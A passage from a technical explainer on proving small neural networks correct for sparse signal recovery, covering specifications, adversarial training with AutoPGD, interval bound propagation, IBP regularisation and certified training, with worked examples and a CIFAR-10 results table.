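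The specification also leaves out noise, which real sensors always have. A proved network still tolerates some noise, because its logits stay a positive distance from zero over all allowed signals, and a small enough change in the measurements can't flip the logits' signs. For the small network, checking the three positions shows that the support stays correct if each measurement is off by less than 0.125. For a larger network, the proof alone doesn't give such a bound. One could be found by treating the noise as an extra input with its own limits and proving the properties for every allowed combination of signal and noise, though Bunel and colleagues did not do this. More noise may also require more measurements. *Support Recovery of Sparse Signals* (Jin, Kim and Rao, 2010) derives how many measurements reliable support recovery needs, and the number depends on the noise level.

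The proof holds for one exact matrix A. If a device's matrix drifts from A, the drift affects the network in the same way as noise. For the small network, errors of up to 0.1 in the entries of A change each measurement by at most 0.1, which is within the network's tolerance.

### Robustness and other partial specifications

Most work on neural network verification proves local robustness, which is much weaker than correctness. A network is locally robust around a test image with a known label if it gives that label to every image within a small distance. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) traces this focus to the discovery that even very accurate networks can change their answer after a small change to the input, which suggested local robustness as a property that could be stated formally.

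A network can be locally robust around one input and still be wrong elsewhere. In the faulty version of the small network, z₃ = a − 0.55 when position 3 holds the value a. The network is locally robust around a = 0.75, since z₃ is positive for every a within 0.1 of it, but it fails at a = 0.52, where z₃ is negative. In sparse recovery, moving from one support to another changes some entry by at least ε, so a neighbourhood of radius less than ε contains only one support. With n = 50 and l = 5, robustness proofs around 10,000 test signals would therefore cover at most 0.5% of the supports.

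Global robustness covers the whole input space. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) treats it as a relation between two runs of the network, roughly that similar inputs must give similar outputs. But a network that gives the same answer to every input satisfies this property, because it doesn't require any answer to be right. Proving global robustness also takes a lot of computation. According to *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026), verifiers for local robustness handle thousands of neurons, while existing ones for global robustness handled at most tens. The sparse recovery properties also cover the whole input set, but each involves only one run of the network, because the signal supplies the right answer.

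Researchers use partial specifications mostly because they lack full ones. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which presents software for specifying and verifying learned models, describes full specifications for images or text as often impractical, if not impossible. For example, nobody can write a formula for whether a photograph shows a cat, and a program that could decide this would make the network unnecessary.

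Sparse recovery avoids this problem because the specification can start from the answer and compute the measurements from it, as the program that generates the training data does. For other problems, it may not be possible to describe the answer fully, but one can still write down conditions that a good answer must meet, such as the operating limits of a power grid.

### Correctness within a tolerance

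In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yichen Yang and Martin Rinard had already worked forwards from the answer. Their specification consists of a set of possible states of the world and a process that turns each state into inputs for the network. In sparse recovery, the state would be the signal and the process would be multiplication by A.

Yang and Rinard's example was a camera above an idealised road. The camera could sit up to 40 units (a unit is roughly 5 centimetres) to either side of the centre line and turn up to 60 degrees either way. A network had to work out the offset and angle from a 32 × 32 grey image. Yang and Rinard divided the possible offsets and angles into 960,000 small tiles. For each tile, they calculated the range of values each pixel could take, then used an exact optimiser to bound the network's output over all images within those ranges.

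Comparing the two ranges gives a limit on the error. If the true offset in a tile lies between 10.0 and 10.1 and the network's output lies between 9.7 and 10.6, the error is at most 10.6 − 10.0 = 0.6. The largest of these limits across all tiles holds for every image the camera can take.

The calculation took about 15 hours on 40 processors. It proved that the offset error never exceeds 12.66 units, or about 63 centimetres, and that the angle error never exceeds 7.13 degrees. Across 99% of the camera positions, the offset error is below 2.65 units. Sampling found actual errors of 9.12 units and 4.08 degrees, so the proven limits were not far off, and the network is quite inaccurate in places.

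The method needs an exact model of how images arise. It also needs a state with few dimensions, because the number of tiles grows quickly with each added dimension. Covering signals of length 50 with five non-zero entries between 0.5 and 1 would take about 6.6 billion tiles 0.1 wide.

In one kind of learned solver for differential equations, the network represents the solution of a single equation, taking a time and place as input and returning the solution's value there. In *Efficient Error Certification for Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, Eiras, Bibi and colleagues (2023) call such a network "globally correct" if its error at the starting time, its error at the boundary and its residual all stay within set tolerances over the whole domain. The residual is the amount by which the network's function fails to satisfy the equation. They adapted a verifier to bound all three quantities. For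 one published network, the largest residual among 10,000 random samples was 0.0011, but among a million samples it was 21.09.

A small residual doesn't always mean a small error, though. Consider the equation u′ = 10u with u(0) = 0, whose solution is zero everywhere. The function u(t) = 0.0001·(e¹⁰ᵗ − 1) starts at the right value and has a residual of only 0.001 at every time, but by t = 1 it has reached 2.2. So a specification can cover every input and still be partial if it concerns a proxy, such as the residual, instead of the error itself. *Rigorous Error Certification for Neural PDE Solvers* (Mukherjee, Fitzsimmons and colleagues, 2026) combines verified bounds on the residual, starting and boundary errors with mathematical estimates for the equation to bound the error in the solution.

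These results narrow Bunel and colleagues' claim to be first. Yang and Rinard had proved a network correct on all inputs of interest, but within a wide tolerance and for a perception task. Eiras and colleagues had verified networks trained to solve differential equations, but through the residual. Bunel and colleagues cite neither paper, although three of them co-wrote the second. Their proof that the network's answer is exactly right every time does seem to be new.

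### Stability of a controller

A natural specification for a controller is that the system should settle at a target from any starting point in a given region. This is a claim about infinitely many future steps, so a verifier can't check it directly. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how to turn it into a condition on a single step.

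The condition uses a Lyapunov function V, a kind of energy that is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. If V falls by at least a fixed fraction κ at every step, it tends to zero and the system approaches the target. The user chooses a box of states B and a level ρ. For every state x in B, with next state x′, the verifier must then prove that at least one of these holds:

- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(x′) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and x′ is also in B

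If V(x) starts below ρ, it stays below ρ and keeps falling, and the system never leaves the box. Every such starting point therefore leads to the target.

For example, suppose the state is one number that follows x′ = 1.2x + u, and the controller sets u = −0.7x but its motor limits u to between −0.2 and 0.2. Near zero, the state halves at each step. From 0.9 it falls only to 0.88, and from 1.5 it rises to 1.6 and keeps growing. With V(x) = x², ρ = 0.81 and κ = 0.04, the condition holds throughout the box from −2 to 2, which proves stability for every start between −0.9 and 0.9. A condition that required V to fall everywhere in the box would not hold, because V rises from states like 1.5.

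This specification depends on a model of how the system moves, much as sparse recovery depends on A. In sparse recovery, an allowed signal that breaks a sign property is one the network gets wrong, but a state that breaks the stability condition may only show that V was a poor choice. The controller may still bring the system to its target from that state.

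## Step one: training on the hardest inputs

Training has to find parameters that give every logit the required sign on every allowed signal. It does this by learning from the signals the current network handles worst.

### The network

Bunel and colleagues first multiply the measurements by several fixed numbers and join the scaled copies into one vector. With 30 measurements and the factors 0.1, 1 and 10, for example, the vector would have 90 entries. This vector feeds a stack of fully connected ReLU layers, in which every unit takes in every output of the previous layer. Each hidden layer also has a skip connection, a direct link to the first layer. The final layer outputs the n logits.

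Bunel and colleagues describe the network only in words and give no layer counts or widths. With two hidden layers, one natural way to write it is

h₁ = ReLU(W₁v + b₁)

h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + U₂v + b₂)

z = W₃h₂ + b₃

Here v is the vector of scaled measurements, and training sets the matrices W and U and the constants b. The term U₂v is the skip connection.

The scaled copies don't let the network compute anything new, because W₁ could apply the same scaling. They can still affect training, since a small change to a weight has ten times the effect if its input is ten times larger. Bunel and colleagues don't explain why they chose this design.

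They report that the skip connections were critical to correctness in all but the easiest settings. One likely reason is that a ReLU unit can't output a negative number, so a network without skip connections needs two units to carry a measurement y unchanged through a layer, since y = max(0, y) − max(0, −y). With skip connections, later layers get the measurements directly and can use those units for something else.

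This matters because the network has to stay small. A verifier can treat a ReLU network as a mixed integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU unit adds a yes-or-no variable for whether it is on, so extra units can make the proof much harder. But adversarial training tends to require a larger network. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) found in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an image classifier needs significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify ordinary images.

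### The loss and the objective

Training needs a number that measures how badly the network does on a signal. Bunel and colleagues use binary cross-entropy, averaged over the n positions. Let s be 1 if the signal is non-zero at a position and 0 if it is zero there. The loss for that position is

−s·z + log(1 + eᶻ)

If the entry is non-zero, the loss for a logit z is log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is 0.05 at z = 3, 0.69 at z = 0 and 3.05 at z = −3. If the entry is zero, the loss is log(1 + eᶻ). In both cases, the loss is small when the logit is far on the correct side of zero, and grows roughly in proportion to the logit's distance from zero on the wrong side.

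The full training problem is

minimise over θ: [ maximum over allowed signals x of loss(x; θ) ] + R(θ)

where θ stands for all the network's parameters and R is a regulariser, an extra term that favours networks a verifier can handle. The inner problem is to find the signal with the highest loss for the current network. The outer problem is to choose parameters that make this highest loss as low as possible.

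Bunel and colleagues adapt the min-max form of adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues introduced. In Mądry and colleagues' version, each training image has a small neighbourhood of allowed changes, and the objective averages the worst loss in each neighbourhood over the data set. Sparse recovery doesn't need these neighbourhoods, because every allowed signal comes with its own correct answer. The maximum can therefore cover the whole set of allowed signals, and a single bad signal is enough to make the objective large.

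A low enough worst-case loss would prove the network correct. Any logit that is zero or has the wrong sign contributes at least log 2, about 0.693, so the average loss is then at least 0.693/n, or 0.0139 for signals of length 50. If the true maximum loss is below this threshold, every sign is right. A correct network can still be above the threshold. The three-number network from earlier has a loss of 0.576 when position 3 holds 0.5, while the threshold for n = 3 is 0.231.

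The signal with the highest loss isn't always one that the network gets wrong. Suppose every logit for a signal of length 50 is on the correct side of zero by 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.644. For another signal of the same length, 49 logits are correct by 5 and one is wrong by 0.1, so the loss is only 0.021. A search for the highest loss would select the first signal, although the network violates the specification only on the second.

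### Projected gradient ascent

The inner search uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the signal. This is a list of n numbers giving how fast the loss rises as each entry increases. Moving the signal a short way along the gradient usually raises the loss, but it may also produce a signal that isn't allowed. Projected gradient ascent therefore alternates between two operations: a step along the gradient, and a projection that replaces the result with the nearest allowed signal. In symbols,

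x ← P(x + η·∇loss(x))

where η is the step size and P is the projection.

The faulty version of the three-number network shows how this finds an error. When position 3 holds the value a, its third logit is z₃ = a − 0.55, which should be positive for every a from 0.5 to 1. The search starts at a = 0.75, keeps the position fixed, and uses only the third logit's loss with a step size of 0.4. The slope there is −0.45, so the first step lowers a to 0.57. The second step would lower it to 0.37, which is outside the allowed range, so the projection moves it back to 0.5. There z₃ is −0.05, so the search has found a counterexample.

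For longer signals, the projection must also decide which entries are non-zero. Bunel and colleagues clip every entry to between ε and 1, then set all but the l largest to zero. Suppose ε = 0.5 and l = 2, and a gradient step has produced

(0.45, 0.2, −0.1, 1.2, 0.3)

Clipping gives

(0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5)

The entry in position 4 is clearly the largest, but the other four are tied for second place. Ranking them by their values before clipping resolves this. Position 1 had 0.45, the highest of the four, so the result is

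(0.5, 0, 0, 1, 0)

This is the allowed signal nearest to the vector before clipping, at a distance of 0.43. Breaking the tie by choosing position 5 would give (0, 0, 0, 1, 0.5), at a distance of 0.58. Ties like this are common because clipping raises every zero entry to ε. Ranking by the original values always gives a nearest point, because keeping an entry reduces the distance more when its original value is larger.

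The example also shows why this search has difficulty changing the support. A zero entry can join the support only by overtaking a non-zero entry in a single step, and the non-zero entries start at 0.5 or more. If it falls short, the projection sets it back to zero, and it starts the next step from there. Small steps therefore change the non-zero values but not the support.

### AutoPGD

Bunel and colleagues use AutoPGD, which adjusts its step size as it runs. It comes from Croce and Hein's *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020), though Bunel and colleagues cite it with the date 2017. Croce and Hein noticed that with a fixed step size, the loss soon stops rising, so running the attack for longer doesn't necessarily make it stronger.

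AutoPGD starts with large steps, to explore the allowed set, and halves them when progress slows. Each new point combines the latest gradient step, with weight 0.75, and the previous move, with weight 0.25. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks whether to halve the step size after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if either fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, or the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

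Croce and Hein compared AutoPGD with six fixed-step versions on 43 image classifiers. With cross-entropy as the loss, AutoPGD beat the best of the six on 32 classifiers, but the average improvement was small. The networks classified 54.0% of images correctly under AutoPGD, compared with 54.8% under the fixed-step version that most often did best.

The choice of loss can matter far more. One classifier was right on 79.67% of images under AutoPGD with cross-entropy, but on only 41.16% when AutoPGD used another loss and targeted particular wrong classes. In the most extreme case, the same change lowered a network's accuracy from 89.48% to zero. Croce and Hein traced the problem in the first classifier to its very large logits, which made almost every entry of the cross-entropy gradient vanish, so the attack had no direction to follow. Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't change the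 network's decisions, but it made the attack much more effective.

The same thing could happen in sparse recovery. If an entry is non-zero and its logit is 20, a small change in the logit changes the loss by only about two billionths as much. A search could avoid this by finding the logit closest to having the wrong sign and optimizing it directly, which would also match the specification better than the average loss does. Bunel and colleagues use the cross-entropy loss for both search and training.

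They also apply AutoPGD to a set of sparse signals, whereas Croce and Hein designed it for small neighbourhoods around an image. Those neighbourhoods are convex, meaning that the straight line between any two allowed points stays inside. The set of allowed sparse signals is not convex. For example, the point halfway between (0.5, 0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1, 0.5) is (0.25, 0, 0, 1, 0.25), which has too many non-zero entries, two of them below ε. AutoPGD can still run, because it projects onto the set again after mixing in the previous move, but Croce and Hein's experiments don't show how well it works on such a set. Their starting step size, twice the radius of the neighbourhood, also doesn't carry over directly.

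### Random corners

Bunel and colleagues run AutoPGD from several random starting points. As a second, much simpler search, they draw a random corner (a signal whose non-zero entries are all ε or 1) at each training step, because corners tended to be the hardest inputs.

Convexity gives some reason to expect this. If the logits were linear functions of the signal, the loss would be convex, and a convex function over a box always reaches its maximum at a corner. Each support gives one such box. But a ReLU network is only piecewise linear, so the maximum may also lie inside the box, where two pieces meet. The artificial network described earlier is correct at every corner but wrong very close to a = 0.75, the only place where its third logit turns negative.

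There are also too many corners to test them all. For signals of length 50 with five non-zero entries, each support has 32 corners, or about 68 million in total. A million random draws would reach less than 1.5% of them. But each draw takes only one run of the network and can land on any support, which partly makes up for AutoPGD's difficulty in moving between supports.

### One round of training

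The training procedure, Algorithm 1 in Bunel and colleagues' paper, repeats the following steps T times:

1. Draw a random corner.
2. Run AutoPGD to find another signal with a high loss.
3. Compare the two losses and keep the signal with the larger one.
4. Compute the gradient of that signal's loss, plus the regulariser, with respect to the network's parameters.
5. Update the parameters with Adam, a standard optimiser that adapts the step for each parameter using running averages of past gradients.

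If the sensing matrix is open to choice, the last two steps can update it as well.

For the faulty three-number network, AutoPGD would search for a signal like a = 0.5 in position 3. Suppose the only parameter is the constant in z₃ = a − c, which is 0.55, and the update uses plain gradient descent. At a = 0.5, the third logit's loss rises with c at a rate of 0.51. A step of size 0.1 lowers c to 0.499, which makes z₃ positive for every a from 0.5 to 1. When position 3 is zero, z₃ is −c, which is still negative as required, so the network is correct after one update. In a large network, the same parameters affect many signals, so an update that helps with one signal can worsen the output for others.

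Most of the computation goes into step 2. Each AutoPGD iteration requires a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient. With 100 iterations from each of five starting points, a single update would take about 500 forward and 500 backward passes, while ordinary training needs one of each. This is practical mainly because the networks are small.

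Step 4 treats the chosen signal as fixed, although changing the parameters also changes which signal is worst. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of a maximum equals the gradient at the point that attains it. But *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) points out that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to adversarial training, because the search doesn't solve the inner problem exactly. If the search returns the wrong signal, the update may not lower the true worst-case loss.

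The procedure ends after T rounds and returns the last set of parameters. At no point does it check whether the network is correct.

### Newer attacks on sparse sets

Attack methods have improved since 2020, especially for sparse changes. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of attacks on image classifiers. It scored each one out of 100 by how close it came to the smallest successful change that any of the attacks found. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, AutoPGD scored 97.5 among attacks that may change every pixel slightly. Among attacks that change as few values as possible, a newer method called σ-zero scored 98.4, while an older method that steps and then projects scored 66.7. Finding the smallest change is a different problem from finding the highest loss in a fixed set, but the gap suggests that projecting onto sparse sets is a weakness.

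Zhong and Liu (2024) studied a problem closer to sparse recovery in *Sparse-PGD*. Their attack may change up to 20 pixels of an image, so it must choose both the pixels and their new values. They say the older step-and-project attack, PGD₀, is very likely to get trapped in local maxima. They also found that momentum and adaptive step sizes, the two main additions in AutoPGD, didn't improve their attack when only a few pixels could change.

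Their own method keeps a separate score for each pixel and changes the pixels with the highest scores. The projection doesn't erase these scores, so an unchosen pixel's score can rise over many steps until the pixel is chosen. If the chosen pixels stay the same for three steps and the attack still hasn't succeeded, the method draws new random scores. The same idea should work for sparse signals, with a score and a separate value between ε and 1 for each position.

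Zhong and Liu's results also show that training with a weak attack can leave a network vulnerable to stronger ones. One network trained with PGD₀ classified 61.1% of images correctly under PGD₀, but only 4.5% under their combination of stronger attacks. Training with their own attack worked much better, and their best network classified 61.7% of images correctly under the same combination. That was still a drop from over 80% under the gradient attack used to train it, mostly because of Sparse-RS, a random search that doesn't use gradients.

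Bunel and colleagues later proved their networks correct, so these results don't show that their training failed. Still, a better search might have reached a correct network sooner or made harder settings feasible.

For changes spread across the whole image, the standard test is still AutoAttack, a set of four attacks Croce and Hein built around AutoPGD. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) chooses combinations from a larger pool of attacks to suit the computing available. For one common measure of the size of a change, the combination that needed the least computing matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 networks. The paper also gives a way to estimate how far a combination falls short of the whole pool, though even the whole pool can miss the true worst case.

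### Why training proves nothing

The true worst-case loss is at least as high as the loss on any signal the search returns, so the search gives only a lower bound on the worst case. A proof of correctness needs an upper bound. For signals of length 50, the search could return one with a loss of 0.001, well below the threshold of 0.0139, but another signal could still have a loss of 3.

Mądry and colleagues offer some evidence that gradient searches usually find losses close to the maximum. For each image they tested, they ran the search from 100,000 random starting points and found many separate maxima with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. They acknowledge that this doesn't rule out isolated maxima with much higher losses. They also searched convex neighbourhoods, so their findings may not hold for sparse signals, where the search has to choose among millions of supports.

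*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes SobolBox, a tool in that year's contest that draws conclusions from search alone. SobolBox samples a network's inputs, uses optimisers to look for the most extreme outputs, and declares the property true if none of those outputs breaks it. Its developer describes these verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound", because the range of outputs the tool finds may be narrower than the true range.

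The outer problem has no guarantee either. The loss is a non-convex function of the parameters, so training can settle on parameters that are far from the best available, even if the search finds the worst signal every time. Training on new signals may also undo earlier progress. When Zhou and colleagues trained their networks with planted errors, learning from a new input often broke the network on inputs from earlier rounds, so they kept the inputs from the most recent rounds and trained on all of them. The problem may be milder in sparse recovery, because their training had the conflicting goal of preserving the planted errors. But Algorithm 1 doesn't keep old signals, so earlier rounds influence an update only through the current parameters and Adam's running averages.

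For some problems, an exact optimiser can find the true worst input for training, as in some work on power flow. This removes any doubt about whether the inner search found the worst input for the current network, but the result no longer applies once the next update changes the network.

Attacks are still useful after training, because a single counterexample makes a long proof attempt unnecessary. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic verifier in the same contest, first uses projected gradient descent to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it computes bounds to try to prove the property.

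## Making the trained network easier to verify

A network can be correct on every allowed input and still be very hard to prove correct. Adversarial training adjusts a network only according to its answers, but a verifier uses guaranteed bounds on the logits, which can differ greatly between networks with equally good answers. Bunel and colleagues' regulariser R(θ) favours networks with tighter bounds.

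An image classifier can withstand attacks on most images even when a verifier can prove it robust on very few. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports on a network adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 against changes of radius 2/255, meaning that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by up to 2. The network classified 73.26% of test images correctly under AutoAttack, but a verifier given up to ten minutes per image could prove robustness for only 1.2% of the first 500 images. Some of the gap may come from errors that the attack missed, but loose bounds probably explain most of it.

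### Interval bound propagation

The simplest way to bound a network's outputs is interval bound propagation, or IBP. It starts with a range for each input and calculates a range for each unit, layer by layer. To find the lowest value of a weighted sum, it multiplies positive weights by the lower ends of the incoming ranges and negative weights by the upper ends. To find the highest value, it does the reverse. A ReLU then replaces any negative end with zero.

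Consider a network with one input x between 0 and 1, two hidden units and one output:

p₁ = 4x − 1, h₁ = max(0, p₁)

p₂ = 4x − 2, h₂ = max(0, p₂)

z = h₁ − h₂ + 0.25

Suppose z should be positive for every allowed x. The network meets this requirement, because z equals 0.25 until x reaches 0.25, then climbs to 1.25 at x = 0.5 and stays there. But IBP can't prove this. It finds that p₁ lies between −1 and 3, so h₁ lies between 0 and 3, and that p₂ lies between −2 and 2, so h₂ lies between 0 and 2. Its lower bound on z combines h₁ = 0 with h₂ = 2, which gives −1.75, and its upper bound is 3.25.

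No single x gives both h₁ = 0 and h₂ = 2. IBP allows the combination because it tracks only a range for each unit, not how both units depend on the same x. In deeper networks, this looseness usually builds up from layer to layer.

The advantage of IBP is that it takes little compute. De Palma, Bunel and colleagues (2022) estimate in *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* that computing all the bounds takes about as much compute as four ordinary runs of the network. Methods that bound each unit by linear functions of the input take more compute as the number of inputs grows, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. This difference matters a lot because training has to recompute the bounds at every update.

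### Unstable units and the triangle

A ReLU unit is unstable if the lower bound l on its pre-activation (its value before the ReLU) is negative and the upper bound u is positive. Otherwise it is stable, and a verifier can replace it exactly with a linear function, which is zero if the unit is always off and equal to the pre-activation if it is always on.

For an unstable unit, a verifier can use a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. Its corners are (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so its area is |l|u/2. For the first unit above, with bounds of −1 and 3, the area is 1.5. IBP in effect uses a rectangle 4 wide and 3 high, with an area of 12. The triangle is a relaxation, meaning that it contains every possible combination of pre-activation and output, along with some impossible ones. At p₁ = 0, for example, it includes outputs up to 0.75, although the actual output is 0.

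In the two-unit network, the triangles give a better bound than IBP, but it is still too loose to complete the proof. The top side of the second triangle limits h₂ to at most 2x, while h₁ is at least 0 and at least 4x − 1. These limits allow an output as low as −0.25, at x = 0.25, so the verifier has to split the problem into two cases, with the second unit off or on. If it is off, h₂ is 0 and z is at least 0.25. If it is on, h₁ is at least 1 more than h₂ and z is at least 1.25. One split completes this proof, but a network with many unstable units may need a huge number.

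If we now divide the weights and constants of both hidden units by 10 and leave the last line unchanged, the pre-activations run from −0.1 to 0.3 and from −0.2 to 0.2, and IBP alone shows that z is at least 0.05. The lowest actual output is still 0.25, so the worst-case loss is unchanged. Adversarial training, even with a perfect search, would therefore not favor this network over the original.

### The IBP-R objective

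De Palma and colleagues designed IBP-R, short for IBP regularisation, to supply that reason. For one training image x, the method minimises

κ·[ maximum over x′ in C₊ of loss(x′; θ) + (ρ/2)·Σ max(0, −l)·max(0, u) ] + (1 − κ)·loss(x; θ) + λ·‖θ‖₁

The sum covers every unit, and IBP gives the bounds l and u. A stable unit adds nothing, because one of the two factors is zero. An unstable unit adds half the product of the magnitudes of its bounds, which is the area of its triangle. For the two hidden units above, the areas are 1.5 and 2. Dividing their weights and constants by 10 cuts the total from 3.5 to 0.035.

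The attack runs over an enlarged set, C₊. For a network that had to withstand changes of 2/255, De Palma and colleagues trained against changes 2.1 times as large. A network that withstands the larger changes tends to have some margin on the smaller ones, which makes loose bounds less of a problem.

The last term, ‖θ‖₁, is an L1 term, the sum of the absolute values of all the parameters. IBP widens a range in proportion to the absolute values of the weights, so smaller weights give tighter bounds. The L1 term also makes it harder to lower the triangle penalty without making the network easier to verify. In the example, dividing the hidden weights and constants by 10 and multiplying the output weights by 10 would shrink the triangles a hundredfold, but the network would compute the same function with the same loose output bounds. This rescaling would raise the L1 sum from 13.25 to 21.35. De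 Palma and colleagues also apply the triangle penalty to the output itself, and the rescaling would not change that part.

The factor κ mixes in the harder objective by rising from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training, while the attack radius grows from zero to its full size. The network therefore learns mostly from unchanged images at first.

In an optional version, which De Palma and colleagues call masking, training drops the triangle penalty for any image on which the attack succeeds. Tight bounds are of little use for those images, because a verifier can't prove a property that is false. Masking didn't help at radius 2/255.

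IBP-R was compared with COLT, a 2020 method that trains a network in stages. At each stage, COLT freezes the earlier layers, encloses their possible outputs in a convex set, and trains the remaining layers against attacks from inside that set. On CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, IBP-R classified 78.19% of unchanged images correctly and 66.39% under attack, and a verifier proved robustness for 61.97%. COLT's figures were 78.37%, 65.66% and 61.88%. The difference in verified accuracy is well within the variation between runs, but IBP-R trained in 9,340 seconds, less than a third of COLT's 30,500. At the larger radius of 8/255, COLT verified slightly more images than IBP-R, and methods that trained directly on IBP bounds beat both, though with much larger networks.

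### What carries over to sparse recovery

Bunel and colleagues use IBP-R as their regulariser and write it as a function R(θ) of the parameters alone. This fits sparse recovery, where a penalty computed over the whole set of allowed signals depends only on the network and the sensing matrix. In image classification, by contrast, the bounds and the penalty vary from image to image.

They don't say how they compute the bounds during training. Plain IBP would give very loose bounds here, because separate ranges for each entry can't express sparsity. Suppose a measurement adds up all 50 entries of a signal with five non-zero entries between 0.5 and 1. The sum must lie between 2.5 and 5, but IBP lets every entry range from 0 to 1 independently, so it gives a range from 0 to 50. Exact limits on such sums are easy to calculate, and the verifier uses them in the second step, so training could also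 use them for the first layer.

Even with exact bounds, the penalty can't always reach zero in a correct network. In the earlier three-number example, a 1 in position 1 gives the measurements (1, 0), a 1 in position 2 gives (0, 1), and a 0.5 in position 3 gives (0.5, 0.5), halfway between them. The third logit has to be negative for the first two signals and positive for the third. If every unit were stable over all allowed signals, that logit would be a linear function of the measurements plus a constant, so if it were negative for the first two signals, it would also be negative for the third. Any correct ReLU network for this problem therefore has at least one unstable unit, and a penalty strong enough to make every unit stable would make the network wrong.

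In sparse recovery, a single signal that the network gets wrong rules out the proof for that position. This limits the strength of the regulariser more than in image classification, where a developer can accept errors on some images in exchange for proofs on others. Bunel and colleagues report that they could regularise more strongly when they also learned the sensing matrix during training. This seems plausible, since a better matrix can separate the supports more clearly and make the network's task easier.

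The other parts of IBP-R are harder to transfer, and Bunel and colleagues mention none of them. Training could use a smaller minimum value to enlarge the set of signals under attack, say 0.4 for a network that only has to handle values from 0.5. Adding signals with a different number of non-zero entries would be riskier, because some of them might have the same measurements as allowed signals. Masking would also work differently, because with a single set of signals it would switch off the whole penalty whenever the search found an error. Training would then focus first on making the network correct and then on making it provable.

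The penalty on the output also needs to change. Each logit has to be positive for some allowed signals and negative for others, so over the whole set its lower bound must be negative and its upper bound positive. The penalty therefore makes sense for the output only if training computes it separately for signals that are non-zero at that logit's position and signals that are zero there.

### Certified training

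IBP-R still trains on attacks and uses bounds only in the penalty. Certified training puts the bounds into the loss itself, by calculating the loss from the worst logits that the bounds allow. This gives an upper limit on the true worst-case loss, while an attack gives a lower limit:

loss found by an attack ≤ true worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from bounds

In the two-unit network, the lowest actual output is 0.25, so the worst-case loss is 0.58. The slope at x = 0.75 is zero, so an attack that starts there doesn't move and returns 0.25. IBP's lower bound of −1.75 gives a loss of 1.91.

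Minimising the lower limit during training can leave a network that is hard to verify. Minimising the upper limit makes a proof easier, but much of the training then goes towards combinations of values that can't occur. The result may be a simpler network that is easy to bound but less accurate. Researchers have applied the same idea to power grids by including bounds on the worst constraint violation in the loss.

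Training with tighter bounds usually gives worse results than training with IBP. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) cites earlier work that attributes this to the loss being less continuous and harder to optimise when the bounds are tighter. Most recent methods therefore train with IBP and use tighter bounds only for verification.

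MTL-IBP and SABR combine IBP with attacks. MTL-IBP takes a weighted average of the IBP loss and the attack loss, with weight α on the IBP loss. SABR attacks the image first, then runs IBP over a small box around the point it found, instead of over the full set of allowed changes. Neither method's loss is guaranteed to be an upper limit on the worst-case loss. With α = 0.1, the MTL-IBP loss for the two-unit network is 0.42, below the true worst-case loss of 0.58. This doesn't make the final result unsound, because a verifier checks the finished network separately.

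### Learning from a robust teacher

Two methods from 2026 add distillation, in which one network, the student, learns partly by imitating another, the teacher. The teacher is an adversarially trained network that is accurate and hard to fool but nearly impossible to verify. The student also trains on IBP bounds, so that it keeps some of the teacher's accuracy but is easier to verify.

De Palma's method, CC-Dist, compares the teacher and student networks just before their last layer. It penalises the squared distance between the teacher's values for the unchanged image and a mixture of the student's values under attack and the student's IBP bounds. Adding the teacher raised accuracy on unchanged images from 79.83% to 81.59%, and certified accuracy (the share of images with a proof of robustness) from 63.51% to 64.43%.

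AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, compares final outputs instead. It trains the student to give the attacked image the same class probabilities as the teacher gives the unchanged one, and adds an ordinary IBP loss. Melis and colleagues suggest this works because it gives the logits a finite target. Cross-entropy with a single correct class keeps falling as the gap between the right logit and the others grows. If the teacher gives two classes probabilities of 0.8 and 0.1, the best gap between the student's logits for those classes is log 8, or about 2.1.

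Attacking the student's input during training is essential. When Melis and colleagues trained a student to match a teacher on unchanged images only, without any IBP loss, the student's accuracy under AutoAttack was 30.72%, compared with the teacher's 72.41%. When the student's training images were attacked, its accuracy was 73.62%.

It is hard to say how much of the recent progress comes from new methods rather than better tuning. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) used an automated search to retune several older methods. Retuning raised SABR's accuracy on unchanged images from 79.24% to 81.96% and its certified accuracy from 62.84% to 64.11%. These results are very close to those of CC-Dist, although SABR doesn't use a teacher.

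These are the results for CIFAR-10 at radius 2/255, in per cent:

| Method | Source | Unchanged images | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | De Palma | 88.23 | 73.26 | 1.2 |
| IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 71.40 | not given | 55.54 |
| IBP-R, 2022 | De Palma and colleagues | 78.19 | 66.39 | 61.97 |
| SABR, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 81.96 | not given | 64.11 |
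| MTL-IBP, retuned | Kaulen and colleagues | 79.87 | not given | 64.54 |
| CC-Dist | De Palma | 81.59 | 70.62 | 64.43 |
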